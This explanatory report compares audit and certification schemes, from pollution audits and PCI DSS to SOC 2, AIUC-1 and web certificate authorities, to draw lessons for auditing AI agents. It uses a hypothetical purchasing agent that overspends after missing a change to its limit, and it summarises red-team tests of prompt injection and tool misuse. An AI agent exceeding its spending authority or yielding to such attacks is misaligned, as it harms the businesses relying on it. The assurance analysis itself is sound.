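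It is hard to tell how much the PCAOB has improved audits, because its rules apply to every firm that audits listed companies, leaving no comparable group exempt. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat did have a comparison group. Many factories there must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

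For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They randomly moved 233 of 473 plants into a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Independent engineers then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' readings, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

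Most reports under the old system were false, with auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits whatever the true figures were. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys, when the true share was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and were more truthful in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

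Emissions from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. The drop was small relative to the variation between plants, and most of it came from the worst polluters. Honest reports could reduce pollution because the regulator had the power to close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. A truthful audit of an AI agent would achieve less if nobody could act on it.

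The experiment changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The work was also easier to check than financial audits often are, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney again, while two competent accountants can honestly disagree about how many of a wholesaler's customers will default.

### The PIP breast implants

Private certification failed in a different way at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. European law required a certifier's approval, so PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to review its design documents and production process. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the industrial gel.

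French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010 and the company closed. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence. AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018) reports that TÜV maintained the fraud was "undetectable" and that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process rather than the implants.

The courts took more than ten years to decide whether TÜV shared the blame. A French court found it liable in 2013, but an appeals court cleared it in 2015, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to test devices or make surprise visits, though they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. In 2018 France's highest court overturned the 2015 decision and ordered a new hearing.

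In a separate case in 2021, an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. The court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff, and DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that there were more than 13,000 plaintiffs. Other French appeals courts reached very different decisions that year. In 2024, France's highest court held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by warning signs, that could have exposed the defects. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) summarises these rulings.

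An auditor does not need a laboratory to compare a company's gel purchases with the number of implants it made. Financial auditors do something similar when they check delivery notes against the accounts. The comparison works because a company that falsifies one set of records often forgets to falsify another. An auditor of AI purchasing agents could likewise compare the vendor's logs with the bank's payment records. The European Union has since required certifiers of medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, but that seems infrequent for a company that hid its gel whenever it expected visitors.

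### Remedies and the evidence for them

After Enron, Congress still let companies pay their own auditors but reduced managers' control over the relationship. A committee of independent directors now has to hire the auditor and set the fee. These directors have less to gain from flattering accounts than the managers do, but they still work for the company being audited.

Congress also barred auditors from selling certain services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, to the companies they audit. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether consulting fees make audits worse, although Andersen's $27 million seems to make the case for the ban obvious. Other ties between auditors and clients remain a problem. The PCAOB's Deloitte report lists apparent breaches of the independence rules involving unpaid fees, financial relationships and employment.

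Rotation limits how long an auditor can stay with a client. In the United States, the lead partner on an audit must change every five years. The European Union also makes listed companies change their audit firm, usually after ten years. A firm that must leave soon has less income to protect, and its successor may notice things the old firm had stopped questioning. But the successor also knows less about the business, and studies disagree about whether rotation improves audits. The PCAOB considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms in 2011 but dropped the idea after companies and members of Congress objected.

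The Gujarat experiment makes the evidence stronger for pooled fees and outside assignment, although it tested them only alongside back-checks. South Korea uses outside assignment in financial auditing. Many of its listed companies choose their auditor for six years and must then accept the regulator's choice for three. The company still pays the auditor, so South Korea's experience can help in judging the effects of assignment but is of little use for judging pooled fees.

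Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy or the businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could pay AI auditors. They recommend none of these yet because so little evidence exists. Insurers are an attractive choice because a lenient audit could cost them money, but they would have no reason to pay an auditor to look for harms their policies exclude.

The Gujarat system would suit narrow tests of AI agents. Many laboratories could check whether a purchasing agent respects its spending limit, so a central fund could pay them and assign the work at random. A second laboratory could repeat some of the tests for much less than it costs to send engineers to a factory. That laboratory would need the same versions of the agent and its underlying model, and would have to run each test enough times to account for variation in the agent's behaviour. Random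 assignment would work less well where only two or three organisations have the necessary expertise.

### Proposals for overseeing AI auditors

Organisations that test the leading AI models have less protection from their clients than financial auditors do. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers usually take part voluntarily and have most of the bargaining power. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may lose access to the next model.

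Manheim and colleagues want their standards board to counter this pressure with rules that an auditor could not secure alone. For example, developers could keep trade secrets, but their confidentiality agreements with auditors would be public, so readers would know what an auditor was not free to disclose. The board would include regulators and the public as well as the industry, because people harmed by AI systems rarely have a say in standards.

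Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to report serious failures even if the developer has already fixed them. They present financial auditing as a precedent, but it is less strict than they suggest. A wholesaler that corrects its inventory figure before publishing its accounts can still get a clean opinion, and investors may never learn of the error.

There is good reason to be stricter with AI, because a developer that trains a model to pass one test may leave the underlying weakness in place, whereas the wholesaler's figure is right once it is corrected. But developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit if they expect every fault they fix to become public, so the disclosure rule would work best where audits are compulsory.

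Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to inspect the people who apply the standards. It would be a non-profit body like the PCAOB, able to pay higher salaries than a government agency. It could fine auditors as well as withdraw their accreditation, and a government would give final approval to its standards. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This goes further than the PCAOB, whose inspectors mostly read files, and is closer to the back-checks in Gujarat. Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists to fund public reports on the quality of audits.

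One danger is capture, in which the people an oversight body should restrain gain control of it. Brundage and colleagues propose drawing many of the board's members from outside the AI and auditing industries and funding it from several sources. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that governments can pose a similar danger. Its funding did not depend on the audit firms, yet a new administration replaced almost the whole board in little more than a year.

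Brundage and colleagues would therefore let several governments appoint and remove board members. That would make it harder for any one of them to take over, but they could deadlock, and other governments might refuse to cooperate. The PCAOB could not fully inspect audit firms in China until 2022, two decades after its creation. Brundage and colleagues expect legal and political barriers to make it hard for foreign auditors to examine Chinese AI systems as well.

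A new body would also struggle to find staff. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist organisations testing the most advanced AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time employees between them. An oversight body would have to recruit from the same small group, leaving fewer people to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, which would reduce the supply further. But they propose training and accrediting more auditors, and letting one firm lead an audit while hiring specialists for parts of it.

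The PCAOB's inspection process would be far too slow for AI. Its August 2026 reports on the Big Four covered inspections done in 2025, mostly of audits of 2024 accounts. On that schedule, a vendor would probably have replaced its agent's model long before anyone learned that the auditor had tested it badly. A small oversight body could avoid much of this delay by starting with narrow tests that a second laboratory can repeat within days, such as the spending-limit test. It could add full inspections of audit firms as more qualified inspectors become available.

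## Certificates that customers demand: payment cards, cloud services and AI agents

Honest pollution reports cut emissions in Gujarat because the state could close a factory. Private companies can apply similar pressure through contracts. A shop that mishandles card numbers can lose the right to take cards, and a software company without an acceptable security report can lose its biggest customers. Businesses are starting to ask vendors of AI agents for a certificate before signing a contract.

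### How five card networks came to share one standard

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard carry payments between the shopper's bank and the shop's bank. As online shopping grew, thieves began stealing card numbers in bulk from shops' computers. Visa started a security programme for American shops in 2001, and Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB wrote their own, so a shop that took all five cards could face five sets of rules for the same computers.

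The card networks merged their requirements into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in December 2004, and in 2006 they jointly set up the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. They had little to gain from competing over shops' security, because a thief who breaks into a shop's computers can steal every network's card numbers. The shops also pay for most of the precautions. Vendors of AI agents would find it harder to agree on a standard, since they would be writing rules for themselves.

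The networks merged their rules into one standard. The Council writes it and trains the assessors, but each network still decides which merchants need an assessment and what happens to those that fail.

PCI DSS has twelve main requirements, divided into hundreds of detailed ones. For example, merchants may not keep a card's security code after the bank has approved the payment, and they must fix critical software flaws within a month. They must also keep logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months ready to search. Two assessors would usually agree on whether a merchant has done these things, which makes PCI DSS a better model for agents than a standard full of words like "appropriate". It is a less useful model for how quickly rules should change, because the Council published version 4.0 in March 2022 and gave merchants until March 2025 to meet all the new requirements.

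### From the network to the bank to the shop

A shop usually has a contract with an acquirer, a bank that collects card payments for it, rather than with Visa. The acquirer has its own contract with Visa. If the shop breaks the rules, Visa penalises the acquirer, which recovers the money from the shop. The acquirer can also drop the shop as a customer, and few shops could survive on cash alone.

The proof that a shop must supply each year depends on how many card payments it takes. Visa uses four levels.

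| Level | Visa payments per year | Usual proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | A report by an outside assessor, or by the merchant's own auditors if an executive signs it |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Self-assessment |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | Self-assessment |
| 4 | Fewer than 20,000 online, or up to 1 million in total | Whatever the acquirer requires, usually a self-assessment |

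Many merchants must also have an approved company scan their internet-facing systems every three months. Visa can move a merchant of any size to level 1 after a breach.

The Council tests the outside assessors, reviews samples of their reports and can suspend them. But the merchant chooses and pays its assessor, as listed companies do with their auditors. In a self-assessment, the merchant fills in a questionnaire about its security and an officer signs it. Millions of small shops can afford this, but a false answer may go unnoticed until a thief finds the weakness.

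Sorting merchants by payment volume makes sense because a shop that takes more payments usually has more card numbers to lose. For AI agents, an agent's spending authority would be a better basis than its vendor's size.

The contract chain can change behaviour quickly. In late 2006 Visa announced fines for acquirers of $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large American merchant that had not proved compliance by deadlines in 2007. It also set aside $20 million to reward acquirers whose merchants complied early. By Visa's count, the share of level 1 merchants that had proved compliance rose from 12% in early 2006 to 77% at the end of 2007. There was no comparison group, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a fast rise.

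A merchant that disagrees with a penalty has few options. In 2010, thieves broke into the systems of Genesco, a shoe and hat retailer. Visa charged Genesco's two acquirers about $13.3 million, and they passed the bill to Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that it had not broken the rules and that the charges were unlawful penalties. They settled, so no court decided either point. A marketplace that suspended AI agents under its own contract could act as fast as Visa, and vendors would want a better way to appeal.

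### Compliance rates and the Heartland breach

Passing an assessment is easier than staying compliant. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells PCI DSS assessments, has measured the share of organisations that met every requirement when assessors checked them partway through the yearly cycle, before any problems found were fixed. It was 11.1% in 2013, 55.4% in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. One missed requirement counts as a failure, and Verizon's clients are not a random sample. Even so, in most years a customer would have been wrong to assume that a company with last year's certificate was still compliant.

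In January 2009 Heartland Payment Systems, an American company that processed card payments for shops, announced a theft of card data. An outside assessor had found Heartland compliant in April 2008. By then thieves had broken into its corporate network, and from there they reached the payment system and copied more than 100 million card numbers.

Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March 2009. A Visa executive said investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of the breach. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, blamed the assessors, who had passed the company year after year.

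Visa's position is almost impossible to disprove, because an investigator who knows how the thieves got in can search hundreds of requirements and will usually find one that the company missed. If Visa treats every breach as proof that the company was not compliant, breaches can never be evidence against the standard itself.

Carr's complaint also leaves out part of the problem. PCI DSS required companies to encrypt card numbers crossing public networks, but not those crossing their internal networks, where the thieves copied them. A company could have met the encryption rule and still lost its data this way. Heartland later built a system that encrypted card numbers from the shop's card reader onwards.

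Verizon's investigations support Visa's side more strongly than any single case does. Verizon reported in 2017 that none of the companies whose card breaches it had investigated were fully compliant at the time of the breach. If compliance made no difference, we would expect some of them to have been compliant. But the investigators knew there had been a breach and probably looked harder than a routine assessor would, so the finding may exaggerate how much compliance helps.

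### SOC 2 and the reports behind the badge

No card network sets rules for cloud providers, so a company that wants to store its payroll on a provider's computers asks for evidence before signing. In the United States, this is usually a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, introduced SOC 2 in 2011, partly because providers had been advertising an older report on financial controls as proof of good security. The law generally doesn't require a SOC 2 report, but large customers often refuse to buy without one.

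The report contains the provider's description of its system and an accounting firm's opinion on the controls. The firm judges those controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Processing integrity means, roughly, that the system does what it should, completely and accurately.

Auditors issue two types of report. Suppose the provider requires a manager to approve every employee's access to customer data. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that this procedure existed on a given date and would work if staff followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests a sample of approvals over a period, usually three to twelve months, to see whether staff followed it. Type 2 is much better evidence, but a new company can get a Type 1 report before its controls have been running long enough to test.

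The provider has a lot of control over what a SOC 2 report covers. Only the security category is compulsory. The provider draws the boundary of the system and designs its own controls, which the auditor then compares with fairly general criteria. An agent vendor could leave out processing integrity, the category most relevant to whether the agent places correct orders. It could also exclude the developer of the underlying model, if the report disclosed this. Auditors may therefore have checked quite different things at two vendors with clean SOC 2 reports.

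Readers need the full report to see this, and the AICPA restricts who may use it. Customers normally get a copy under a confidentiality agreement, while everyone else sees a badge on a website. SOC 2 also has no pass mark, so a provider can truthfully say it has completed an examination even if the auditor gave a qualified opinion or the report lists dozens of failed tests.

Some SOC reports may have little value. The Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, has reported warnings from accountants that promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports threaten the reports' credibility. Much of the pressure on credibility comes from software companies that automatically collect a provider's evidence and refer the provider to an auditor. The AICPA has been working on ethics guidance about these companies, covering referrals, advertising and conflicts of interest.

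The most detailed accusations concern Delve, an American start-up that sold this kind of software. In March 2026 an anonymous writer published an analysis of hundreds of leaked draft reports, alleging that they were nearly identical and that some contained the auditors' conclusions before the auditors could have examined any evidence. Delve denied producing fake reports and said that independent auditors issue the final ones. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, cut ties with it in April. If the allegations are true, Delve's defence only shifts the blame to the auditors, whose judgement customers thought they were getting.

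The AICPA relies on peer review to catch bad work. Every three years, an accounting firm has another firm inspect a sample of its audits. The Journal of Accountancy reports new guidance to help these reviewers spot problems in SOC 2 work. After Enron, Congress replaced peer review with PCAOB oversight for the auditors of listed companies, but nobody has created an equivalent body for SOC 2.

### How far SOC 2 has changed for AI

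The AICPA issued the draft of the current criteria in September 2016, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017). At that time, accountants were not considering software that someone could persuade to make a payment.

The AICPA published a draft replacement for its SOC 2 criteria in October 2026. Its new AI topics include AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data poisoning and the risks of automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). These are "points of focus", which help an auditor decide whether a provider meets a criterion. A provider does not have to satisfy each one, so an auditor could consider prompt manipulation without running any attacks on the agent.

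The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may use them earlier. That would be more than eleven years after the draft of the current criteria.

In November 2026 the AICPA also proposed changes to how providers must describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). For agents, the description may matter more than the criteria, because customers learn from it which agent, model and tools the auditor examined. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, an announcement for a training session, treats it as an open question when a provider's use of AI is relevant to an examination.

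### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in July 2025. Its main advantage over SOC 2 is that testers attack the agent to see how it responds.

AIUC included the text of the standard in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. The July 2026 release of the standard has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Each requirement comes with controls that a vendor "should" have and others that it "may" have. Some requirements are entirely optional, and it seems odd that these include flagging high-risk outputs for a person to review and letting users stop the agent while it is working.

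The adversarial testing requirement calls for tests at least every quarter. Testers try to get past the agent's restrictions, hide instructions in the material it reads, and trick it into misusing its tools. Other requirements call for outside experts to test every quarter for harmful answers, invented facts, replies outside the agent's purpose and unauthorised tool use. An accredited audit firm reviews the vendor's controls once a year. The quarterly tests matter because a vendor could replace the model soon after the yearly review.

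AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. Early in 2026, for example, it merged a requirement to document approvals of system changes into a broader one on accountability. Frequent revision suits the technology far better than the AICPA's schedule does. But a vendor certified in January may have met different requirements from one certified in October, so a customer needs to know which release the auditor used.

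Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes how a vendor gets the certificate. AIUC first compares the vendor's existing controls with the standard and helps fill the gaps. It then tests the agent by attacking it, and the audit firm examines the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first audit firm that AIUC approved, and Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, announced its approval in November 2026.

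Certified vendors include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help auditors, received its certificate in May, and its software also supports AIUC-1 audits. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its own agentic systems had gone through more than 900 tests, but did not say how many the system failed or how many involved its use of tools. BlackLine, which sells accounting software, received its certificate in November (Bramwell, 2026).

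No law requires vendors to get the certificate. They seek it because they hope it will help them sell, and AIUC has been making it easier for buyers to ask for. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that keeps a public register of cloud providers' security controls, began letting providers add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. More than 250 security chiefs and other security leaders from large companies belong to a consortium that helps shape the standard. People in these jobs typically decide which agents their companies may buy, so they could play the role Visa played for cards by writing the certificate into their contracts. But vendors can join the consortium too, and KPMG did so when it got its certificate.

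In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai (2026), the head of the audit firm Schellman, writes in *Schellman CEO* that it combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. A customer would learn about the vendor's general security from the SOC 2 report and about the agent from AIUC's tests. The combination is sensible, but the SOC 2 examination will use the old criteria until the AICPA approves the new ones.

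### One requirement, from text to evidence

The requirement closest to the purchasing agent's overspending is D003, which covers "tool calls", the commands an agent uses to operate other software such as a payment system. The vendor must have safeguards that prevent the agent from using these commands to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions outside its intended role.

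AIUC gives the example of an agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund. To decide whether the vendor has met D003, an auditor would look for system settings that show which tools the agent may use and how the software checks each command. The auditor would also look for a limit on the size or number of transactions and a record of past commands. The vendor may also require a person to approve sensitive actions, but that control is supplementary.

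These documents show that safeguards exist. To check that they work, a companion requirement, D004, has outside experts test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. In the refund example, the testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and exceed its role. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an unofficial copy of an earlier release, says an auditor would expect a test report, which must set out the risks tested, the methods, the findings and the deadlines for fixing any problems.

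D004 doesn't specify how many attacks the testers must try, or how many may succeed before the agent fails. In AIUC's example, the test report states the threshold for passing, and the customer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That is reasonable for a customer who reads the report, but a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell an agent that resisted 1,000 attempts to overspend from one that resisted ten.

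It is also doubtful whether D003 and D004 would have prevented the bad server order, in which the agent missed a change to its spending limit. An auditor would have seen that the agent had a limit and kept within it. To find the fault, a tester would have had to change the limit while the agent was working, which D004 does not specifically require.

AIUC-1 does include the missing safeguard, a check of each command against current policy before the software carries it out, but only in the "may" part of a related requirement. A cryptographic identity for each agent, which would help connect the buyer's logs with the supplier's, is also a "may". The vendor must log its own agent's actions, but the logging requirement does not provide for matching those logs with another company's.

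### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is also popular with AI vendors. The certificate covers a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, put someone in charge of managing them, audit itself and correct failures. It can leave out any of the 38 controls in the annex if it justifies the omission.

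The logging control in 42001 requires an organisation to decide when its AI systems should keep event logs, and at least to keep them while a system is in use. Unlike a product standard, it does not specify what a purchasing agent's logs should contain. A vendor could therefore meet it with records that don't show the agent's spending limit at the time it placed an order.

The certificate usually lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. It can be useful evidence that a vendor has thought about its risks and knows who is responsible for them. But an auditor can issue it without running test attacks on any of the vendor's agents. Schellman, which sells both audits, presents them as complementary, with ISO 42001 covering how the whole organisation governs AI and AIUC-1 covering one use of it.

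42001 is ahead on rules for auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the companies that audit and certify organisations against 42001. They must use people who understand AI and allow enough time for the audit. 42006 builds on a general standard for certifiers, which bars a company from certifying a client's management system immediately after advising on it. National accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow these rules, but a customer must still check that a particular certifier is accredited.

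### AIUC's many roles

Certification schemes usually divide power among several bodies. AIUC-1 does so much less than the others.

| Scheme | Writes the requirements | Approves the assessors | Decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Council set up by the card networks | The same council | The assessor, or the merchant in a self-assessment |
| SOC 2 | AICPA | State boards that license accounting firms | The accounting firm |
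| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | National accreditation bodies | The certification company |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | AIUC | AIUC |

AIUC also runs the technical tests and sells insurance for agents that have passed. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, compares this arrangement to credit ratings. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser also cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

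AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused expensive damage. This is a better answer than the rating agencies had, since they did not have to pay when a bond they had rated highly defaulted. But the incentive applies only to the agents AIUC insures and the harms its policies cover. KPMG's announcement, for example, does not mention insurance on its system. The incentive is also weaker if AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers, and a large claim might arrive years after AIUC has been paid for the certificate.

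The insurance does not address AIUC's role in preparing vendors for its own tests. Desai warns that if a firm helped to design the controls it is evaluating, its objectivity "deserves scrutiny". Desai's article is about the developers of leading AI models, but the warning is relevant to AIUC, which by Schellman's account helps vendors fill gaps in their controls, tests the result and decides whether to certify it. Schellman does not advise vendors, so its part of the audit is more independent, though the vendor chooses the audit firm from a list that AIUC sets.

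Scope is another weak point. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, which leaves the vendor to decide what counts as one and which of its agents to certify. AIUC proposed a usable definition to the Financial Stability Board, so it could presumably add one to its standard. Even with a definition, a vendor could certify its most cautious agent and sell a riskier one under the same brand. Customers should check that the certificate names the agent, tools and model they are buying.

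AIUC is fairly candid about these limits. It discloses its commercial interest in audits and warns that relying on a few testing methods could give many customers the same false confidence. It also accepts that a vendor's certificate does not prove that a customer has set up the agent properly. For example, the vendor of the purchasing agent could hold a valid certificate while the buyer gives the agent access to the wrong bank account.

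An outside body could take over approving audit firms, as happens with 42001. A second laboratory could back-check a random sample of AIUC's tests, as in Gujarat. The joint offering with the AICPA includes neither, at least as Desai describes it. Splitting up AIUC's roles would take time and money, and a start-up that fills all of them can revise its standard every quarter. Still, if large customers begin to require AIUC-1, a company with a financial interest in the outcome will decide which agents can be sold to them.

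### Whether certified companies have fewer incidents

No one has published a comparison of incidents involving AIUC-1-certified agents and similar uncertified ones. The standard is less than eighteen months old, and most of the certificates are newer than that. ISO/IEC 42001 is older, but there is no good evidence that it reduces incidents either. SOC 2 has existed since 2011, and customers still have little evidence of its effect on breaches.

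The best numbers come from simpler schemes. Cyber Essentials, a British government programme, certifies organisations for five basic precautions, such as installing security updates and limiting who has administrator access. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that gap must reflect who signs up, since companies that volunteer for a security check were probably more careful to begin with. Still, the gap is so large that the precautions themselves probably explain some of it.

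Certification can also attract dishonest companies. Edelman (2011) studied websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an American company that certified sites for a fee, and found them more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. A dishonest site has more to gain from a seal if getting one is easy. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly checks in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe settled.

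Cyber Essentials requires a few specific precautions known to stop common attacks, while TRUSTe relied heavily on websites' accounts of themselves. AIUC-1 combines elements of both approaches. Its tests are closer to real conditions than any questionnaire, but Zeltser points out that vendors can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone.

AIUC may soon be able to produce better evidence than anyone else, because it holds both the test results and the insurance claims. If it insures only certified agents, it can't compare them with uncertified ones. But it could check whether agents that failed more tests before certification later caused more claims, and publish the results.

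## Website certificates: enforcement by the companies that control access

Browser makers such as Google and Mozilla decide which issuers' website certificates their browsers accept, and websites have little reason to buy certificates from an issuer that browsers reject. Browser makers have used this power several times since 2011 without a court or regulator. No outside body could withdraw AIUC's right to issue certificates if it certified dangerous agents.

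### How a browser decides to trust a website

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to make sure it has reached the bank and not an impostor who has redirected the connection. The bank's server sends a certificate, in this case a small file that links the site's name to a public key. The matching private key stays with the bank. The browser then makes three main checks:

1. The name in the certificate matches the site's address, and the certificate has not expired.
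2. The signature on the certificate comes from a certificate authority that the browser trusts. Authorities usually sign with an intermediate key, so the browser follows a short chain of signatures back to a "root" on its list.
3. The server can sign data with the private key, which an impostor who had merely copied the certificate could not do.

Before signing a certificate, the authority checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name, for example by asking the applicant to put a random code on the site. For some certificates it also checks the company's legal identity. It does not check whether the site's operator is honest, and many fraudulent sites have valid certificates.

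A browser normally accepts a certificate for any site from any authority on its list. A bank may choose a careful authority, but an attacker who breaks into a careless one can still create a certificate in the bank's name. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, put the number of trusted authorities at about 600 in 2011. ENISA noted that websites had little reason to pay for a more secure authority, because doing so did not protect them from fraudulent certificates issued through less secure ones. Customer demand, which drives SOC 2 and AIUC-1, therefore does little to make certificate authorities careful.

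### Shared rules, separate lists

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules, the Baseline Requirements, through the CA/Browser Forum. The rules cover how to check that an applicant controls a site's name, how long a certificate may last, and how quickly an authority must revoke a faulty one (within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault).

The Forum cannot punish anyone. Its rules have force because browser makers adopted them as a minimum for getting onto their lists of trusted authorities (Clint Wilson, *Discussion Period Begins*, 2025). Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which authorities to trust through a "root programme". An authority must pass an outside audit every year, usually against criteria called WebTrust or a European equivalent, and it chooses and pays the auditor. It must also report its own mistakes. Mozilla hosts many of these reports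 on a public website where anyone can question the authority.

A certificate authority can pass its audits and still lose Chrome's trust. Google requires each authority to provide value to Chrome's users that exceeds the risk of keeping it, according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). This test is much vaguer than anything in PCI DSS, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether an authority meets it. But it lets Google act on a pattern of small failures that would not individually justify removal.

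### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the country's government. In November 2010 PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that its management system met two European standards. An intruder entered its network the following June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July 2011. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled.

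DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when an automatic comparison of certificates with office records resumed after a failure. It revoked the false certificates it knew about but did not promptly tell its customers or the government. It had missed one for Google's sites, which an attacker used to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning displayed by Chrome, which had an extra check for Google's own sites. Most browser makers removed DigiNotar within about a week, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. ENISA notes that DigiNotar had weak administrator passwords and no antivirus software despite its yearly audits.

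Symantec, an American security company, was a much larger authority. In 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Symantec admitted issuing 23 test certificates in the names of five organisations without their knowledge. Google then found more of these certificates in a few minutes by searching public logs, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015). Symantec looked again and found another 164 test certificates, plus 2,458 for site names that nobody had registered.

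In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, published suspicious certificates found in the same logs. Some came from CrossCert, a Korean company that could issue certificates on Symantec's behalf. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, an investigation confirmed that CrossCert had wrongly issued 127 certificates.

Symantec's auditors had caught some of its faults but missed others. Their reports for 2015 listed the test certificates and employees with unauthorised access to the issuing system, but Mozilla raised no objection when it received the reports. Symantec admitted that it and its auditor, KPMG, had failed to notice that some required audits of its partners were missing. Symantec also did not notice until 2017 that CrossCert had narrowed its own audit to save money.

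Browser makers could not drop Symantec overnight without breaking a large part of the web. Chrome first stopped accepting new certificates from Symantec's old system. In April 2018 it rejected those issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it rejected almost all the rest. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another certificate authority. A gradual removal like this would be worth copying, and regulators have no similar way to wind down one of the Big Four audit firms.

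Entrust's fault in 2024 looks trivial by comparison. About 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies, and Ryan Dickson, who works on Chrome's root programme, alerted Entrust to the problem. Entrust argued that the omission harmed nobody and that replacing the certificates would disrupt its customers. It kept issuing faulty certificates at first and proposed changing the rule. The rules gave it five days to revoke the faulty certificates, but by 1 May, almost two months after the alert, it had revoked only 55% of them, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*.

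Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises. Mozilla followed, and Entrust (2025) announced in January that it was selling its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor. The penalty was severe for leaving a link out of certificates, but an authority that cannot replace certificates on time when the error is harmless would probably also be late replacing them after someone stole its keys.

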